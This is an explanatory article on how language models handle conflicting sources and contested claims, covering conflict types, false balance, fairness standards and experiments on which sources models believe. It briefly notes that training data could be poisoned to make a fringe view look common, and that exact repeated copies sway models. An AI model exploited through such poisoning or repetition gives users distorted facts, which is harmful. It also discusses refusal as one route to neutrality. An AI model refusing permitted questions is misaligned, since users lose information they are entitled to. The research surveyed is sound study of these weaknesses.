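# How language models should handle conflicting sources and contested factual claims

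## What kinds of conflict between sources are there?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and many people now ask them factual questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia. On many of these questions, the sources disagree. For example, two studies of the same drug reach opposite results, two governments give different accounts of a border clash, or an old web page gives a figure that a newer page has updated. The model must then favor one side, report the dispute, or assess the strength of each side.

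How a language model should respond depends largely on why the sources disagree. Some disagreements concern a contested claim, meaning a claim of fact on which informed people or credible sources differ. Others concern values, since people can agree on all the facts and still want different things. Many turn out not to be real disagreements, because one source is out of date or the sources cover different things.

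### Where a model gets its claims

A claim in a model's answer can come from model memory, retrieved sources or the user. Model memory is what the model learned in training. Papers call it "parametric knowledge" because training stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Model memory becomes outdated because it ends where the training data end, so developers often add a search step that finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. These documents are retrieved sources, and answering from them as well as from memory is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The user may also state something as true while asking about it.

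Most earlier experiments tested conflicts between a model's memory and either a document or a user. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, studied all three sources together, because real conversations often combine them. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions preceded by an assertion from a user, a document or both, and varied which assertions were correct.

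A model also receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation begins. The company that runs the service usually writes it, and the user normally does not see it. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, the prompt in the company's own apps supplies current information, for instance about Anthropic's products, and encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively. A system prompt can thus contain facts, but it matters here mainly because it can set rules for handling claims from other sources.

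*MillStone* (2025), drawing on an earlier survey, distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between a model's memory and the text in front of it, between two pieces of that text, and within the memory itself, where different ways of asking a question bring out different answers. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives a simple example of the first kind. When someone asks who runs Amazon Web Services, the model's memory gives the outdated answer, Andy Jassy, while a retrieved document correctly names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

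The document can easily be the source that is wrong, too. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the answer was faithful to a page the search had found, but the page was a joke in a forum thread. A model therefore can't always trust the document, and the Amazon example shows that it can't always trust its memory either.

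If background facts greatly shift a model's prediction, that can be a sign that the facts are wrong, but it does not show whether the model's memory is more reliable. Pham Van and Tran kept a question fixed, gave a model either right or wrong background facts, and measured how far those facts shifted its prediction of the first word of the answer. Wrong facts shifted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, more than right ones did. But when the facts were wrong, the average shift was almost the same whether the model would have answered correctly on its own (0.375 on their measure) or not (0.367).

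### How often sources conflict

The best-known estimate of how often search results conflict comes from Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took questions that an existing dataset had labelled unambiguous, so that each should have one factual answer, and collected up to ten Google results for each. Paid annotators considered each result separately and found more than one answer for about 25% of the questions. Those questions had 2.47 different answers on average, and at least half of the results supported a single answer for only 29% of them. There will often be no majority answer, although the annotators' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most results supported it.

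The 25% is a rough figure. The definition of conflict was deliberately broad, counting any two different answers even if the texts did not strictly contradict each other. One annotator labelled each question, and when an author rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed was fair rather than excellent (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rate was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how". Pham Van and Tran cite other researchers' much higher figure of 57% of web queries, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on what people ask and how strictly one defines a contradiction.

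Even carefully edited sources can contradict themselves. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts at random from English Wikipedia and used an AI tool to look for other passages that contradicted them. The tool flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23, or 3.3% of the sample. This is a lower bound, since the tool may have missed some. In the team's larger collection of contradictions, over half were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so such contradictions are in the training data as well as in search results.

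### Five conflict types

Sources can disagree because one gives the wrong year or because the science is disputed, and a model that treats these cases alike will get at least one of them wrong. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts search results into five categories by whether and why the sources disagree, and describes how a sensible person would be expected to answer in each case.

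| Conflict type | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict: the sources agree, apart from wording or detail | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt | When did the Titanic set sail? One page has "10th April 1912", another "April 1912" |
| Complementary information: the answers differ but can all be true | Combine them, without staging a debate | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city |
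| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes: the answers are incompatible and the sources argue for a side | Describe the debate and summarise the views neutrally | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? |
| Outdated information: the answers are incompatible because the truth has changed | Give the newest answer, and mention older ones only as older | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38 |
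| Misinformation: at least one source is probably false or misleading | Disregard that source and answer from reliable ones | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? April 4, 2017, though one page has May 30 |

In the last category, "misinformation" covers any source that is wrong on a factual question, even if nobody meant to deceive. The *Prison Break* page, for example, looks like an honest mistake, since May 30 is the day the season ended.

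The hardest types to tell apart are complementary information and conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the biggest in the world by land area, and Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers. One person can believe both, so the right answer explains the two meanings of "biggest" and does not present the sources as disagreeing. Sometimes only the full document shows which type applies. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles were about different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car.

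A model that mistakes the type of conflict can mislead readers. For example, three sources retrieved for the question of how many people have been on the International Space Station give 258 as of May 2022, "over 260", and 279 as of March 2024. Cattan and colleagues show an answer that presents 258 and "over 260" as a difference of opinion. A reader would think the number is disputed, when it rose because more people flew to the station. The better answer gives 279 with its date and labels the earlier figures as old.

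A model should also present sources on fasting and diabetes side by side, because they do disagree. A few small human studies found that intermittent fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs, while other advice warns people with diabetes against it. A model that mistook this disagreement for outdated information would report only the newest page, even though a newer study is not necessarily better.

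Of the 458 search queries in their collection, 161 have no conflict, 115 have complementary information, 115 have conflicting opinions or research outcomes, 62 have outdated information and 5 have misinformation. The researchers picked queries from datasets they knew to be rich in conflicts, so these figures don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. They suspect that misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages low. Although the advice to put glue on pizza got through, this explanation seems plausible for the top ten results on ordinary questions.

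In experiments by Cattan and colleagues, telling models the correct type of conflict raised the share of answers with the expected behaviour by about 24 points. Models have more trouble identifying the type themselves. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran the classification task on most of the same queries in October 2026. The most accurate model they tried, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right category 70% of the time. Every system did badly on misinformation, but there were only four test cases, too few to conclude much.

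### Facts, causes, definitions and values

The category of conflicting opinions or research outcomes is very wide. It includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and the prescribed response to each is a neutral summary. That seems right for the question about human nature, but it may not be enough for paracetamol, since some trials are larger and better run than others, and a summary that weights every trial equally hides this from the reader. In any dispute of this type, it helps to ask what exactly the parties disagree about.

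Sources may disagree about a measured fact, about what caused it, about what a word means, or about what matters. Researchers who study arguments make similar distinctions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) separates factual, causal and evaluative disagreement. *TruthSplit* (2026) separates conflicts of value, such as liberty against equality, from differences of definition. An example of a difference of definition is two people who both defend "rights" when one means freedom from interference and the other means a claim to receive something.

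A single policy question can involve all four kinds of conflict. Suppose a city has charged drivers to enter its centre for two years, and someone asks a model whether the charge has worked and should stay. The number of cars entering before and after the charge began is a measured fact, though cameras and travel surveys may give different totals. Whether the charge reduced that number is a question of cause, since a new rail line may have opened in the same year and traffic might have fallen anyway. Whether the charge "worked" also depends partly on the definition of congestion, which can mean the number of vehicles or the time each one spends queuing, and one can change without the other. Whether faster buses justify a fee that falls hardest on low-paid shift workers is a question of values, so traffic counts can't settle it.

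A good answer would handle these parts separately. It can give the counts with their dates and methods, which would be lost if the whole question were treated as a matter of opinion. On the cause, it can say what the studies compared and how well they rule out the rail line. It can state both meanings of congestion and what each implies. On the fee, it can describe what each side cares about without taking a side, since treating this part as fact would hide a judgement about who should pay.

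People may also misjudge which part they are arguing about. *Why They Disagree* analysed three debates about the risks of AI. Differences over values were not the largest source of conflict in any of them, though one might expect them to be, while differences over how the world works and what will happen were consistently high. The speakers were mostly experts or close to it, so the pattern may not hold for the general public. Still, it is some reason to check what the parties claim about causes before treating a heated dispute as one about values.

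### False balance and false certainty

A model can misstate a dispute in two opposite directions. One is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) lists it among 38 kinds of bias found in news and similar texts. The example given is a writer who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but adds that it is equally fine for others to go on questioning it. Menzner and Leidner trace the habit to journalists' well-meant wish to let readers hear both sides and decide. Presenting both sides works for opinions and interpretations, but not for facts that anyone can check, where the truth need not lie in the middle. Interest groups can also exploit false balance, since an industry that cannot win on the evidence may gain a good deal from the appearance of an open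 debate. Accusations of bias, fair or not, can push journalists to over-correct by adding talking points that have no factual basis.

False certainty is the opposite fault, in which a model presents one account as settled when credible evidence supports more than one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested for something close to this in model memory. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which they could verify two differing accounts, and put them to 32 models without any documents. The best performer, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. One question concerns Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. Omitting one of those dates does little harm, so the score is better read as a measure of omission than of harm. The same omission would matter much more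 in an answer about whether a treatment works.

The same model can have both faults. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of unsuitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it hedged on questions with a single correct answer, and gave only one viewpoint, or leaned strongly towards one, on open questions. Making such a model more cautious on every question would improve its answers to the open ones but make the hedging worse.

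## What would count as a fair answer to a contested question?

Calling an answer one-sided or falsely balanced assumes a standard of fairness, and there are several. A model could give every position equal space, or space in proportion to its support. It could describe each position in words that its holders would accept, cover all the reasonable views, or state which position is probably right and how sure it is. These standards lead to much the same answer on many questions, but to different answers when the evidence favours one side and a large group of people rejects that evidence.

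### Equal space

Giving each side equal space is the easiest standard to apply, because the writer doesn't have to judge who is right and anyone can check the result by counting lines. It is also popular with the public. News Literacy Matters, a media-literacy site, describes a Pew Research Center survey in which three-quarters of the public wanted reporters always to aim for equal coverage of every side. Most of the journalists surveyed disagreed.

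American broadcasting once had a looser rule of this kind, the Fairness Doctrine. From 1949 it required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints, partly because frequencies were scarce and the market might not carry every argument. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe the rule led stations to avoid controversial topics, and critics of neutrality warned against giving equal air time to fringe views.

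The main complaint against equal space is that it can make the evidence look evenly divided when nearly all of it is on one side. Boykoff and Boykoff made this complaint about climate coverage in 2004, and other critics have since argued that journalists give both sides equal space out of habit, even in such cases. The complaint matters less if readers correct for this themselves, so psychologists have tested whether they do.

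In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed every participant a table of how many experts on a panel took each side. The experts were film critics or economists, depending on the study, and the counts were real. A control group saw only the table. Another group also read one comment from an expert on each side, with a clear explanation of how the comments had been chosen. Everyone then rated how much the experts agreed.

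The comments affected people's judgments even though everyone had the exact count. People who read them distinguished less sharply between issues on which experts largely agreed and issues on which experts were split. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about one-third less likely to see a consensus.

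Koehler suggests several possible causes. One is that people find it hard to discount evidence even when they know how someone selected it. In an older experiment, people watched an interview with a prison guard they knew was unusually cruel, and still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Another is that two opposing comments may pull readers' estimates towards fifty-fifty.

Earlier studies had mostly similar results. Koehler reviews several in which newspaper articles that gave "balanced" coverage of the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers see more disagreement among experts. Two other studies had mixed results, and in one of them opposing articles made readers less uncertain about one of the issues. So false balance can mislead readers, but it doesn't always.

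### Due weight

Under due weight, a writer includes the minority view but gives it less room and tells readers how little support it has. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy is that editors should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, defends a stricter neutrality, in which writers present all sides without even insinuating that one is correct. Some broadcasters have moved towards due weight. Koehler quotes the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, under which reporters should acknowledge when the evidence weighs heavily on one side. The BBC's governing body gave similar advice on science.

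Some evidence suggests that emphasising expert consensus helps. Imundo (2021) reports three experiments on climate change in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the text also gave the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University (2022), emphasising the broader consensus then reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

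Koehler is less hopeful and calls weight-of-evidence reporting "an imperfect remedy" in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. The two results are compatible. Koehler's experiments show that opposing comments distort readers' impressions despite an exact count, but not that the count is useless, because nobody read the comments without it. This suggests that a language model should state the weight of evidence in plain words and use few vivid quotations from a small minority. None of these experiments used chatbot answers, though, and a reader who can ask follow-up questions may find a false impression easier to correct.

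Deciding which sources are reliable is the harder problem. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2018 survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC had a right-wing bias and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it had a left-wing bias. A model that gives the BBC a lot of weight will therefore look partisan to many people on both sides. Counting retrieved sources does not avoid the problem, since ten news stories may all repeat one press release. On a question of values, there may also be no body of evidence for an answer to be proportionate to.

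### Descriptions that each side would accept

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test to check whether someone understands the other side. A writer explains the views of political opponents, and passes if people who hold those views cannot tell the explanation from one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

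One way to judge a model's answer is to ask whether the people who hold a view would accept the model's description of it. This test exposes straw men. Giving each side equal space does not, since a writer can fill half a page with an opponent's worst arguments. But an accurate description of a belief is not evidence that the belief is true. A model could explain the flat-earth theory to its adherents' complete satisfaction without helping the reader learn the shape of the Earth.

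### Maximum equal approval

A related, measurable standard comes from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), which proposes that on a controversial topic a model should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show candidate answers to people on both sides and ask whether each one fairly represents their view alongside other views. Among the answers that equal shares of each side approve, they would choose the one with the highest approval. Formally, the model should maximise s₁(y) subject to s₁(y) = s₂(y), where s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the shares of the two sides that approve of answer y.

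Someone might ask whether the city from the previous section should keep charging drivers to enter its centre. The approval figures below are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping the charge | 90% | 50% |
| Gives each side's best case | 65% | 65% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 40% | 40% |

Arguing for the charge gets the highest average approval, 70%, but the two sides' approval rates are 40 points apart. Each of the other two answers gets equal approval from both sides. The model should give each side's best case, because 65% of each side approves of that answer and only 40% approves of the other.

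Real surveys will rarely produce exact equality. If the two-sided answer had scored 66% and 63%, only the empty answer would have met the condition, though both sides like it less. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a more careful definition. It first discards any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. From these it chooses the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. The empty answer drops out at the first step, and the two-sided answer wins with a gap of 3 points against 40.

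If the possible answers vary smoothly, and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, there is exactly one best point. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so the frontier crosses the line of equal approval once. With only a few candidate answers, the rule can sacrifice a lot of one side's approval for a small gain on the other. For example, it ranks an answer with 63% approval on both sides above one with 90% and 62%.

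Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive American policy questions, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, generated eight answers to each, and had 7,434 people rate four answers each on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which model wrote them. Every issue had an answer that averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Answers with one short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. Answers that took the reader's own side did only slightly better, at about 0.75, and scored below 0.5 with the other side. The two-paragraph format came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

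Some participants resisted balanced answers more than the averages show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side, and the researchers think this is because some people disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". The main results measure whether participants approved of the answer, whereas Stray first proposed asking whether it fairly included their view. The two ratings correlated strongly, but when people rated fairness, the balanced answer scored at most 2% lower on average than an answer on their own side.

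### When one side rejects the evidence

Suppose that ten studies have measured the charge's effect on traffic. Nine found that traffic fell by about 12%, even after allowing for the new rail line, and one found no fall. Most opponents of the charge don't believe the nine. An answer that reports this count gets approval from 90% of supporters and 25% of opponents, while an answer that says "studies disagree" gets 50% from each. Neither answer has higher approval from both sides, so both stay on the frontier. The rule then selects "studies disagree" as the neutral answer, though a reader would call it false balance.

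Stray replies in the original post that constant hedging about the shape of the Earth would be tiresome because the fact is so well supported. But a model should, in Stray's view, include the best flat-earth arguments if the user is a flat-earther, in the hope that the better arguments will win, and perhaps also if a consequential policy debate depended on the question. Stray also expects people who care about accuracy to give a lower rating to an answer that omits important evidence. Developing this idea in 2026, Stray and colleagues predict that each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which should push answers towards the facts. They add that most real controversies involve values as well as facts.

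The prediction about accuracy answers only part of the objection. In the invented case, supporters' approval does fall from 90% to 50% when the answer is vague, but the vague answer still wins because opponents dislike the accurate one even more. The rule would select an accurate answer only if enough people who reject the evidence still thought the answer treated them fairly. This might happen, since an opponent could read that nine of ten studies contradict their position, see their best objections stated well, and agree that the answer included their view.

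Nobody seems to have tested maximum equal approval on factual questions yet. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) listed telling the truth as a separate goal and planned to test factual questions with a known answer. But the 2026 study used only questions of value and left the effect on factual accuracy to future work. So far, maximum equal approval has good support as a way to present disputes over values, but very little for disputes over facts.

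A fair answer also depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on people rather than ideas. If there is room for k sides in a population of n, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should have a place. With four sides, any like-minded quarter of the public gets one. This rule is fair to people, but it would also admit a false belief held by a quarter of the public. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* warns that bad actors could game such a measure, and Stray accepts that someone might poison a model's training data to make a fringe view look common.

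Others object that treating two sides equally favours the side that already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that weaker groups are often smaller, so equal treatment gives them more than their proportional share, and that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one. They leave open the possibility that some disputes may call for giving one side's approval more weight.

### Overton pluralism

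The Overton window is the range of positions that the public treats as acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, defines an answer as Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the reasonable answers to a question. This improves on two-sided standards, which leave out positions in the many disputes that have more than two sides. An answer is reasonable under this definition if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, so a popular belief can qualify whatever the evidence.

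*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned the definition into a measurement. About 1,200 Americans each answered three of 60 questions on politics and personal values. For each question, they wrote down their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped people by their votes, treated each group as a viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered by a model if its holders rated that model's answer at least 4 on average. A model's overall score is the share of viewpoints it covered on each question, averaged over all questions.

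They found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage score of 2/6, or 0.33. About two-thirds of participants held those two viewpoints, so a second version of the score, which weights viewpoints by popularity, is 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

Across all questions, scores ran from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, where 1 is full coverage. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the figure to only 0.69. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current ones. The unweighted score also needs some caution because some groups were very small. Each question had about 60 participants, and on one question the method split them into 19 groups. On diversity programmes, the only viewpoint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered belonged to 1.7% of participants,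 about one person.

A model that covers more views may look less neutral. On the political questions, o4-mini had the best coverage, yet another survey had ranked it the second most slanted model. Across the seven models in both studies, coverage and perceived neutrality correlated at −0.41. This correlation is suggestive, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

A larger problem is that a model can raise its coverage by adding views. Stray and colleagues point out that the score never penalises length or the irritation one group feels when reading another's case. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that validity should be measured alongside coverage, because a system can look more pluralistic by generating unsupported views. This already matters in practice, because *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains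 models to cover a wider range of views and scores them on the same 60 questions, with another model in place of the human raters.

### A verdict with stated confidence

People often ask a question because they want an answer, and a list of opinions may not help them. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall warns that some models present all sides so persistently that users may be left without a clear sense of what is going on. He wants models to represent competing claims fairly when an issue is contested and to answer decisively when the evidence is overwhelming. Forum AI has an interest in this conclusion because it builds evaluations of this sort, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

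A verdict is useful only if its stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about four in five of the claims a model calls 80% likely are true. A verdict can also include the minority view. In the congestion example, the model could say that the charge almost certainly reduced traffic, that the size of the fall is less certain, and that one study disagrees. Hertsgaard (2025), in *Reporting the Truth When Politicians Lie*, recommends a "truth sandwich", in which the reporter states the facts before and after a false claim so that readers never see it alone.

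A model may be wrong or overconfident and repeat the error to everyone who asks. A two-sided answer gives readers some chance of noticing the mistake. And when a question depends on values, an estimate like "80% likely" has no clear meaning.

### Can an answer be neutral at all?

Some of these standards promise a kind of neutrality, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral. The idea of neutrality already rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. A moderate position between left and right isn't neutral, because it is also a position. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also can't be fully verified, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

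They also give technical reasons. The training data and the people who rate answers introduce biases, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a lopsided answer. These reasons seem weaker than the philosophical ones because they show only that neutrality is hard to reach with present methods. The authors partly concede this by calling the removal of bias an unsolved research problem.

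Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of these apply to single answers. A model can refuse to answer, present all reasonable views, give a slanted answer and label the slant, or avoid the question by offering related information. For example, if a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, the model might say what ages the schools serve.

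Three more approaches apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, match each user's slant, or openly describe its own. The last approach is a market of varied models, so that no single slant dominates. Every approach has drawbacks. Refusal frustrates users and can keep useful information from them, and presenting all views can overload readers or make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues count refusal as fair, which is in tension with their own argument that inaction favours the stronger side.

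Treating all users alike may be the easiest of these to check, because a tester can pose as two different users, ask the same question, and compare the answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief.

The impossibility argument is strongest for values. A count of cars entering a city does not become partisan because someone dislikes it, although reporting that count and not the cost to drivers may be partisan. Stray argues that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. If the evidence is better on one side, a fair answer will persuade some people, and this alone does not make it biased.

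### One question under every standard

Suppose a resident asks, "Did the congestion charge cut traffic, and should we keep it?" The ten studies are the same as before. Besides supporters and opponents, a small group wants to keep the charge but exempt low-paid shift workers.

| Standard | Did it cut traffic? | Should the city keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | One paragraph on the studies that found a fall, one on the study that found none | One paragraph for keeping it, one for scrapping it |
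| Due weight | Nine of ten studies found a fall of about 12%; one did not | The main arguments, in proportion to their place in reliable sources |
| Ideological Turing Test | Each camp's reading of the studies, as that camp would put it | Each camp's case, as that camp would put it |
| Maximum equal approval | Possibly "studies disagree", if opponents think the count is unfair | Each side's best case |
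| Overton pluralism | Includes "it made no difference", if many residents believe that | Includes the exemption for shift workers |
| Verdict with stated confidence | Almost certainly yes | No verdict without first choosing whose costs matter most |

On traffic, the resident would learn nearly the same thing from an answer that gives each view due weight as from one that gives a verdict, and either would tell them what they need to know. Giving each view equal space would suggest that the studies are split, and a description that each camp accepts would leave the resident to guess which camp has read the studies correctly.

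A good answer handles facts and values separately. It can use due weight or a verdict for the facts, and describe the values in terms each side would accept. But the standards built around two sides would leave out the shift workers, and due weight would include them only if reliable sources had already covered them. A model that follows the combined approach should still check whether a third group has a stake in the answer.

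## Which sources do models believe when they are given no guidance?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't say which sources it should trust, so the answer depends on habits the model picked up in training. Researchers study these habits by giving a model contradictory sources and recording which one its answer agrees with. In this section, saying that a model "believes" a source means only that its answer agrees with that source.

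Part of the selection happens before the model reads anything. In the standard RAG design, a ranking program splits pages from the search results into passages and keeps the few that best match the question. The search engine may rank unreliable pages lower, but no later step checks who published a passage unless a developer adds one.

### Match with the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of which sources models believe without guidance. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which the web disagrees, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side, had two models label each page's position, and kept only the pages on which the two models agreed. From each page they took the passage that best matched the question. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and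 2,208 passages in the version for LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the five models they tested.

The model then received one passage arguing "yes" and one arguing "no", and had to answer from those two alone. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and the model saw each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, if a passage against aspartame was paired with ten opposing passages and the model agreed with it in 15 of the 20 trials, its win rate would be 75%.

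Passages that closely matched the question had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references, adding information or rewriting in a more objective tone either had no effect on win rates or lowered them, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised win rates substantially.

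In the congestion example, a blog post titled "Did the congestion charge cut traffic?" would therefore have an advantage over a careful evaluation titled "Network performance, year two". The blog post would probably have a second advantage, because the ranking program also selects for a match with the question.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore signs of reliability that matter to people. This is fair for the signs they tested, but they never showed the models a web address, date or page heading, so the models could not have used a publisher's reputation. Ignoring the added references may not be a fault, because a language model wrote them into the passage and a reference that nobody can check does little to make a claim more likely. One of the successful edits also added a sentence stating the passage's position outright, so the models may have favored that passage because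 it was clearer. The passage that best matches the question is also sometimes the better source. For example, one page says coral snakes live in Africa and another lists only American habitats, because the pages are about different groups of snakes.

### Named sources

To test whether models favour some publishers over others, researchers have to name the publishers and keep everything else equal. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this with invented people, companies and buildings, so that models could not answer from memory. They gave 13 open models two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which version was right. They first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each one to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. They measured how much these attributions changed the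 probability of each answer.

Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private persons and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

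Trusting a civil registry over a stranger is sensible for a date of birth, but favoring institutions is a worse rule when they have an interest in the answer. Schuster and colleagues warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people with little power are sometimes the better witnesses. They tested only simple facts for which both versions were equally plausible, so their results do not show how much more readily models would believe an implausible claim if it came from a government.

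Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable way to find out which ones it will believe. Schuster and colleagues also asked models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate passages from 1 to 5, the ratings barely predicted which passages the models believed.

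### Repetition and order

Models are more likely to favor a claim that appears many times in the search results, even when the copies add no evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested this with one government table and social media accounts that gave a different value. The right-hand column below shows the change in average preference, in percentage points, from the case with one table on each side.

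| What the social media side had | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 |

Every model switched from the government's version to the social media version when shown two tables, but kept to the government's version when shown one table that named both accounts. So repeating the text mattered far more than the number of sources behind it. A careful reader would give some weight to a second witness but none to a second copy of the same post. People have a milder form of this weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before.

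This is a problem because ten news stories may all repeat one press release. However, the experiment used exact copies, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is when stories reword each other, as real ones do. Real systems could easily delete exact copies, but deleting every similar passage would also remove independent reports that agree.

The order of the sources also affects the answer, so both teams showed every pair in both orders. A model that always chose the first table would agree with each source half the time and appear to have no preference between them. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias showed weaker source preferences, so these models' real preferences may be stronger than measured.

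In most of these cases, a model had no good reason to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to unlabelled tables, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it an average above 50%.

### Web pages of mixed reliability

Experiments with invented facts can isolate one influence at a time, but real search results mix them all. Ge, Wu and colleagues therefore used real search results to build the CONFACT dataset, described in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They started with 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had ruled true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

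One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency repeated the claim, while the BBC wrote that Pogba called it "total fake" and planned to take legal action. A reader who knows the two outlets can settle the question quickly, but the models in the baseline tests received the five best-matching paragraphs and no background on the publishers.

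Answering directly from those paragraphs, LLaMA-3.1 was right on 71.4% of the 611 questions, Mistral on 77.6% and Qwen-2 on 78.4%. The right answer was "no" for 486 of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%, higher than all three models.

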